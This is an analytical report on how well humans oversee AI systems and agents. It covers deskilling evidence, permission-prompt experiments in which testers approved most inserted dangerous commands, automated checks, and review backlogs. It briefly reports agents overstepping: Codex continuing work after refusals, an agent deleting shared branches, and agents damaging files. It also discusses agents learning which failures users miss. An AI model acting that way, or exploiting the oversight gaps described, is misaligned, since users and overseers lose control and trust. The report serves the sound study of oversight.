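Experience with an algorithm may change people in two ways. The habituation effect is the difference between how well people perform with an algorithm after long experience with it and how well they perform when they first use it. The skilling effect is the difference between how well people perform without an algorithm after getting used to it and how well they would perform if they had never had one. If doctors with no AI experience detect 30% of growths unaided, and similar doctors who have just lost access to their AI detect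 25%, the skilling effect is −5 percentage points.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each with experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did the procedures in both periods.

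Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would start using AI, and other things changed at the same time.

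Workload changed the most. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase, rather than the AI, could have caused the fall. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier ones.

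The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They also acknowledge that the rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest, which can happen when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

Two other results make simple skill loss a less convincing explanation. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain this, since either would lower detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which matter most for cancer, also hardly changed.

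A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the first and last phases were about the same after adjustment for differences between patients.

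The trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the trial also measured something different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any effect in Poland may therefore have been a change in behaviour that disappears once doctors stop using AI. Such an effect would still matter for oversight, because people who supervise an AI system keep working with it.

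### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extends it. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer": agents produce more plans, messages and actions than a user can follow, so the user starts approving them without careful thought, gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it.

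They then describe how approvals from tired users could also make the agent worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training might reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find even less to question, and their approvals would become even less informative. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

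The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can produce more than users can follow | Shown in particular cases | For example, the 7,230-word log behind one short answer |
| People accept wrong suggestions from systems that are usually right | Shown | Experiments, often with artificial tasks or high error rates |
| Regular AI use weakens unaided skill | Disputed | A fall in Poland, no significant change in Norway |
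| Overseeing agents weakens the ability to oversee them | Inferred | Other kinds of automation, short studies and users' own reports |
| Careless approvals distort an agent's training | Inferred | Developers use human feedback, but the distortion is a prediction |
| Training then produces agents that are harder to oversee | Inferred | Users' preference for agreeable chatbots makes it plausible |

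Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", but related research supports parts of it. They cite a study in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels from people using DiagnosUs, and found that correcting the bias in those labels made the classifiers better at spotting rare cancerous cells. Human bias can therefore carry over into a trained model. But the experiment involved only one round of training on medical images, so it didn't test whether an agent and its users make each other worse.

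Researchers could test the central claim by following two similar groups for several months, with only one group supervising agents, and then giving both the same faulty work to check. The claim would have direct support if the supervisors caught fewer errors than the other group, and fewer than they had at the start.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to read, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. That is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The feedback loop also depends on how developers train their models. If they rely less on human approval and more on feedback from other models, careless users will do less damage, but careful users will also do less to correct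 the model.

### When it makes sense to trust the system

Relying on an accurate system can be rational, because checking takes time and can introduce new errors. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues often chose to check less when the stakes were low or the AI had done well before.

In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would probably have done better on these cases if they had deferred to it more.

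Even the mammography experiment supports this objection to some extent. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right rating for 28 of the 40 later mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages that Dratsch and colleagues report hold for those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced group would therefore have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion.

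Whether deference reduces errors depends on the failure rate (*f*), the detection rate (*d*) and the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects (*a*). Suppose that every catch corrects an error and every false alarm creates one. Review then lowers the total number of errors only if

*f* × *d* > (1 − *f*) × *a*.

Suppose the insurance company's system drafts 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct drafts. She misses 40 errors and introduces 198 new ones, so customers receive 238 wrong decisions instead of 100. Her review would reduce the total only if she wrongly changed fewer than about 0.6% of the correct drafts.

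But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 2 of the 100 failures are refusals of urgent surgery, and each causes $100,000 of harm. Every other error, including any the reviewer introduces, causes $100. Both refusals are among 500 claims for urgent surgery, where the system's error rate is also 1%. The company could accept every draft, review every draft, or review only the drafts for those 500 claims.

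| Policy | Wrong decisions | Severe failures let through, on average | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every draft | 100 | 2 | $209,800 |
| Review every draft | 238 | 0.8 | $103,720 |
| Review only urgent surgery claims | 107 | 0.8 | $90,610 |

Accepting every draft produces the fewest errors but the most harm, because it removes the only safeguard against the two severe failures. Reviewing every draft does less harm if a severe failure causes more than $11,600 of harm. Below that, the errors the reviewer introduces do more harm than she prevents. Counting her pay, which these figures leave out, would make the third policy look even better.

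The third policy works only if the company knows in advance where severe failures are likely to occur. It also assumes that the reviewer catches severe failures as often as ordinary ones, and that she keeps catching 60% of failures even though nearly every draft she reads is sound. The experiments on rare targets and automation bias give reason to doubt that.

The reviewer will not learn from experience when to be suspicious. The system makes one severe error in every 5,000 drafts. If she reads 50 drafts a day from the full mix of claims, she will see a severe error about once every 100 working days. Each day without one will seem to confirm that she can safely check less.

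## How often do people stop an AI agent's harmful action?

When Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers by inserting dangerous commands among an AI agent's ordinary permission requests, the testers stopped about one in seven of the dangerous commands. Severe errors that occur once in 100 working days are hard to study on the job, because researchers would have to wait for one and then find out whether the reviewer missed it. Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, so researchers can insert a dangerous request instead of waiting for one, and see who approves it.

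### How a permission prompt works

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely by default but needed the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. It paused to show the user the command and ran it if the user approved. Users could also tell it not to ask again about similar commands, or switch the prompts off.

Refusing an agent's request blocks one command, but the agent may then look for another way to do the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

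The prompt also shows the command rather than its effects. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the damage in 31 of them. In 80 reports, the agent was allowed to act without asking.

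### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited testers for a coding study and gave them a purpose-built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

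The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which another model checks actions and can block them before they run, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) and did no worse in long sessions. The published counts also show how much the testers and the automated check overlapped.

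| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. They were therefore a poor backup, at least when they had to review every prompt.

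### How far to trust the 13.6%

The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower. The testers had nothing to lose, and someone asked to delete a database in a practice workspace may reasonably assume that the deletion doesn't matter. They would probably take more care with their employer's customer records. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while harmful actions at work can be much harder to recognise.

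With 1,053 testers, the average is precise to within about two percentage points. But because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the average can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. An employer could deal with the first situation, but not the second, by choosing reviewers well.

Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, then refusing 5% of harmful ones late in a session was barely better than refusing prompts at random.

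The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect fading attention, or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been different from the start. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while 40% are hurried and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If only the hurried testers reach 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% without anyone's attention changing. Testing the same people early and late would separate the two explanations, although seeing the first dangerous command might make them more alert to the second.

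Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant approvals. But he points out that this one still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check did somewhat worse on risky actions from real sessions, missing 17% of 52.

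These are good reasons not to assume that the 13.6% rate applies everywhere. But even if people at work stopped dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission prompts.

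The 97% approval rate is by itself weak evidence of carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every command when few are dangerous. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers must be refusing nearly all the others for different reasons, such as that the command is unnecessary or takes the work in the wrong direction.

The 97% also excludes every action that triggered no prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

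The 39% is just as hard to interpret. A user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design. Plans may also give people more to disagree with.

What people are asked to review probably affects how often they stop a harmful action. A user can compare a plan for a whole task with what she wanted, but a permission prompt shows her one small step, often in the middle of other work, and she has to figure out what it would do.

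Some evidence suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

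Developers also seem to watch for an agent misunderstanding the task more than for danger. In the same survey, 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they knew what the end result should be and didn't care which commands the agent used to get there. The survey gap may also partly reflect how often each problem occurs.

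Reviewing an agent's plans can't replace reviewing its commands, because some harm appears only in the details. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project). A plan to delete old branches would have sounded fine, but the agent searched the shared server for branches matching a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

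Researchers could measure how much the unit of review matters by showing some people a harmful step in a plan and others the same step in a permission prompt. They can't measure this from the usage data because the plans and prompts contained different problems.

### What developers say about their own decisions

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. More than three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

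This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, since a clearly dangerous command should get extra attention. The two studies involved different people, and survey respondents may overestimate how careful they are. People also can't give risky requests more attention until they have read enough to see the risk.

The interviews suggest why people stop reading. One practitioner said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of what the agent produced. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time.

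Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, Wu and colleagues found that 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would make developers more careful, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes them less so.

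### Rules that leave the decision for later

If people approve too much when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding in advance what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

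People in one group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model let 8 actions run automatically and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 excessive ones. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

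| Permission design | People | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model decides which actions to refer | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules group blocked harmful actions least often. The difference from the first group is statistically reliable, but the difference from the second is less certain. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions, so the first group did not do better merely by refusing everything.

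The rules decided few actions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 excessive actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the user, who approved 133 when asked. In total, 148 excessive actions went through.

Choosing "ask" explains why the rules protected people no better than ordinary prompts, but not why they did worse. When asked about an excessive action, the rules group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The rules group saw fewer prompts, so an excess of prompts can't explain its higher approval rate.

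Part of the gap may be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain why the rules group blocked less overall, since the 40% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt that their rules already protected them, though Yan could not establish the reason. People in the rules group felt about as much in control as everyone else.

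In the second group, the model referred all excessive actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them. The effect of an automated check therefore depends on what happens after it finds a problem. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions without asking the user first, so it depends less on the user's decision.

Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they had not requested but may have found helpful. Other approvals are harder to explain as a preference. Before the simulated day, people had said whether an assistant should ever do certain things. Those in the rules group later received "ask" prompts for 56 excessive actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, and people may have been less careful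 than usual because no real money or messages were involved.

### Why 60% and 13.6% are hard to compare

The people in Yan's first group, who had no software experience, stopped 60% of excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The difference between these rates doesn't show that the first group was better at supervising agents.

In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions (39%) were excessive. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw one dangerous command per session, so for a tester who had already answered 50 prompts, it made up less than 2% of the prompts she had seen. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so Yan's participants had the easier task.

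The studies also differed in other ways that could matter as much as rarity. Yan described each action in plain language and told people their job was to supervise the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands and thought they were in a coding study. The kinds of action differed too, since going beyond a request isn't the same as being clearly dangerous. The two results can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

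The approval rate also depends on the share of actions that are bad. Yan's first group refused about 60% of excessive actions and 6% of necessary ones, so they approved 73% of all actions. If they judged equally well but only one action in 100 was excessive, they would approve 94%, and only about one refusal in 11 would stop an excessive action. A manager who saw approvals rise might think the group had become careless, although their judgement had not changed.

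A fairer test would place the same seven excessive actions among 18 actions for one group and among 700 for another. If the second group caught fewer, the cause would be the rarity of excessive actions or the longer session, rather than the kind of action or the wording of the prompt.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four ways they supervise agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Someone who stops reading permission prompts may be putting their effort into one of the other methods.

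Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports a more favourable view of human oversight. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

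That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed the setting once they found it. And the figures are averages for groups of users, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions manually were the ones who interrupted more.

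The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. Most turns may need no intervention, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But if interruptions were unrelated to danger, they would reach only about 9% of harmful turns, and some would come too late. Experienced users can protect people better than that only if they recognize harmful turns and interrupt them in time.

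The available data on why people interrupt AI agents don't settle whether they stop harmful actions. Anthropic had Claude work out the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users of all levels of experience. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but most of the listed reasons concern getting the work done.

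Independent data also show that people remain active. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. They did this about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

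Yet an automatic scanner found more new vulnerabilities in code written almost entirely by agents (0.47 per 1,000 lines) than in code that people wrote themselves (0.12). The projects may have differed in other ways, but a user can object to half of what an agent does and still let security flaws through.

The survey by Wu and colleagues is more direct evidence against the favourable view. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use other safeguards more, as we would expect if experienced users were replacing one kind of oversight with another. They also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent did ask. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show how anyone's habits changed with experience.

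*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising agents on manipulative websites achieved better outcomes, often by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions at the same time, and some missed actions while switching between the two.

Whether interrupting an agent is weaker oversight than approving each action depends mostly on whether the harm can be undone. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong file, a user who interrupts a minute later can restore the old version and may have avoided dozens of approval prompts. If it emails a confidential document to a customer, interrupting a minute later is too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would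 take about four irreversible ones.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment shows that this advice would fail if those changes were mixed in with hundreds of routine prompts. A user who sees only four prompts a day has time to read each one and check what it would do, but the experiment did not test how many dangerous commands that user would stop.

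## What happens when output grows faster than reviewers' time?

People can check every decision carefully only when there are few to check. The insurance company's system drafts 100,000 decisions a day. Reading them all, at two minutes each, would take about 417 eight-hour shifts. The company would probably not have bought the system if it had to pay for that much review, so most drafts go out unread.

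### How many failures partial review misses

Suppose the company reviews a random 1% of drafts, which takes just over four shifts a day. The system fails once in 10,000 drafts, and reviewers catch half of the failures they see. Ten failures occur every day, but only one lands in the sample every 10 days, so reviewers catch about one of the 200 failures that occur every 20 days.

If the system produces *N* drafts, a share *p* are failures, reviewers read a share *r* of all drafts, and they catch a share *d* of the failures they read, the average number of undetected failures is

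*Np*(1 − *rd*).

Here that is 10 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.5), or 9.95 a day. Even perfect reviewers would reduce it only to 9.9, because they would still see just 1% of the drafts.

The formula assumes that the reviewed drafts are a random sample, so failures are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed drafts. It also assumes that *d* stays the same however much reviewers read, and that each caught failure is corrected before it does harm. It leaves out errors that reviewers introduce by changing sound drafts.

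A fixed staff reads 1,000 drafts a day however many the system produces. If output doubles, reviewers still catch one failure every 20 days, but 400 now occur in that time. Making the system more accurate doesn't necessarily help the reviewers. If output grows tenfold and the failure rate falls to a tenth, customers still receive about 10 failures a day, but reviewers catch only one every 200 days.

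### Waiting, hurrying or choosing

Reviewers who can't keep up can let cases wait, spend less time on each, or review only some of them.

When nothing may go out without approval, output that exceeds reviewers' capacity has to wait. Suppose the company requires a person to approve all large claims, and 1,100 arrive each day but its staff can handle only 1,000. After 100 working days, 10,000 claims are waiting, and a new one takes two working weeks to reach a reviewer. No faulty draft has gone out unreviewed, but thousands of customers whose drafts are sound are waiting for their money.

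Reviewers can sometimes catch more failures by hurrying. If they spend one minute on each draft instead of two, they can read 2% of the drafts instead of 1%. If their detection rate then falls from 50% to 30%, they catch 0.6% of all failures instead of 0.5%. They do worse only if the detection rate falls by more than half. But when reviewers already read everything, as with the large claims, hurrying adds no coverage, so any fall in the detection rate means they catch fewer failures. Hurrying tends to look like an improvement in both cases, because a manager can easily count the drafts people read but not the failures they overlooked.

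### Code review under load

Software companies already face this problem. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, and engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to review 45 times as much at the same pace.

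The filing doesn't show that people have stopped reviewing the code properly. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code is used without human changes. Claude also does some of the reviewing.

People would have even less chance of checking everything Anthropic's agents do. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Checking each decision for 10 seconds would have required more than 16,000 full-time workers, about three times the company's staff. People could review the roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in about three shifts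 a day, at two minutes each, but this would not show what the screening had missed.

The best evidence on how reviewers experience the load comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. The survey asked some respondents to compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI helped write the code.

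| Change since AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly wrong more often | 40% | 26% |
| Authors can't explain their changes more often | 49% | 26% |

Some of the pressure came from colleagues. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". However, more reviewers said that missing context in change descriptions had become less common than said it had become more common.

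The answers are memories and impressions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part. Newman and colleagues did not measure how many faults reviewers missed. Still, the answers suggest people are responding to the load partly by hurrying.

Public records show how often people review AI-written code, though not how well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% and reviews only by other agents for another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

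Duma and colleagues found that in projects with pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure may therefore have more to do with which projects use agents than with how people treat the agents' code. Some maintainers, the people who look after a project, may also read a change and approve it without leaving a comment.

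About 26% of human review comments on AI agents' code changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of comments on human-written changes. Counting comments would therefore overestimate how much people evaluated the agents' code.

Review coverage may be improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell steadily over the period it studied. In every month, though, projects accepted agents' changes faster than changes written by people. This could mean people examined the agents' changes less closely, or that those changes were simpler.

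### When each case takes longer to check

Two minutes per draft may also be too little once an agent does more of the work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents, called Magentic-One, that exchanged 90 messages over one question about presidents' birthplaces and still got the answer wrong. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If each of the insurance company's 100,000 decisions came with a log that long, reading them all would take 6,250 shifts a day instead of 417.

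Understanding a log also takes more than reading it. Epperson and colleagues gave six people with experience of language models this log and a similar one, with 15 minutes for each. Using the researchers' debugging tool, the participants read for about 10 minutes on average before they tried to change anything. They already knew that the agents had failed and what the right answer was, which reviewers at work usually don't know.

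A user who cares only about the answer can skip the log and look up the birthplaces on a map. But checking the answer isn't always enough, as the fruit-fly scientists found when their agent reached a correct number by a wrong method. Better tools could also shorten the work, since these logs were raw text. The extra effort is much smaller in ordinary code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. If each round took as long as before, a team with no spare time would still have to review about a tenth fewer changes.

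### A queue of unfixed software flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software has produced a large queue. Its models find possible flaws, people check many of them, and the maintainers of the affected projects decide whether and how to fix them. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
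| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. It has confirmed many other flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, with another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers. The flaws were found through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to find security flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference between the counts. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Maintainers have fixed 4% or 12% of the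 reported flaws, depending on the count.

The queue is growing quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and is openly critical of the project. Its comparison also overstates the gap, because it uses the lower count of fixes and because patches come later than discoveries. But even 629 fixes in total is very few compared with the findings added in those eight weeks.

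Delays are risky here because attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. Anthropic has tried to shorten its queue by sending nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This moves the checking to people who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor ones, and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

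By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what KIberblick describes as an avalanche of reports from all sources.

### Choosing the riskiest cases

Reviewers can find far more failures if they know where to look. Suppose the insurance company scores each draft for risk and its staff read the 1,000 with the highest scores. If those drafts contain 4 of the day's 10 failures, reviewers catch two a day instead of one every 20 days, 40 times as many for the same work. The formula still works if *s*, the share of failures that fall among the reviewed drafts, replaces *r*:

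undetected failures = *Np*(1 − *sd*).

In a random sample, *s* equals *r* on average. A good risk score makes it much larger.

The score has to rely on something people or software can see before the review, such as the amount of money involved, the type of claim, or how confident the system seems. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studies whether the size of a code change and the types of file it touches can predict how much reviewing it will need. That could help a team plan its work, but a small edit that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous, such as changing one digit in a payment limit.

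Low confidence often signals an error, but a score based on confidence can miss errors the system makes with high confidence. Suppose the system has low confidence on 6 of the 10 failures, while on the other 4 it misreads an exclusion clause with high confidence. The score might select four of the low-confidence failures and none of the high-confidence ones, so reviewers would do worse on the high-confidence failures than if they had picked drafts at random. They would still find two failures every day, all of them low-confidence, and might conclude that the score works well. If the company then used their findings to improve the score, it would learn more about low-confidence failures and nothing about the others.

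Newman and colleagues' interviewees described errors that a risk score would probably miss, though the study did not test one. Some AI-written changes pass every test and fix the intended problem, yet cause damage elsewhere that only an expert in that code would foresee. In one case, an AI-written fix would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team realised this only after accepting the change. Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change based partly on who had written it. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work, because a good engineer's name on it no longer shows that the engineer checked it.

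A severity score can also fail to help reviewers prioritize if almost every flaw is rated urgent. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer with 100 reports and time for 20 gets little help from a score that rates about 92 of them high or critical. This matters because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company considers severity, along with maintainers' existing load, when deciding whom to contact.

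Selective review also makes it harder to estimate how often the system fails overall. The outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real flaws, yet Stenberg rejected more than half of the 34 he assessed. Both figures can be right because the firms checked only 17% of all findings, prioritizing severe ones, and counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Their rate therefore doesn't show how many of the unchecked findings are real.

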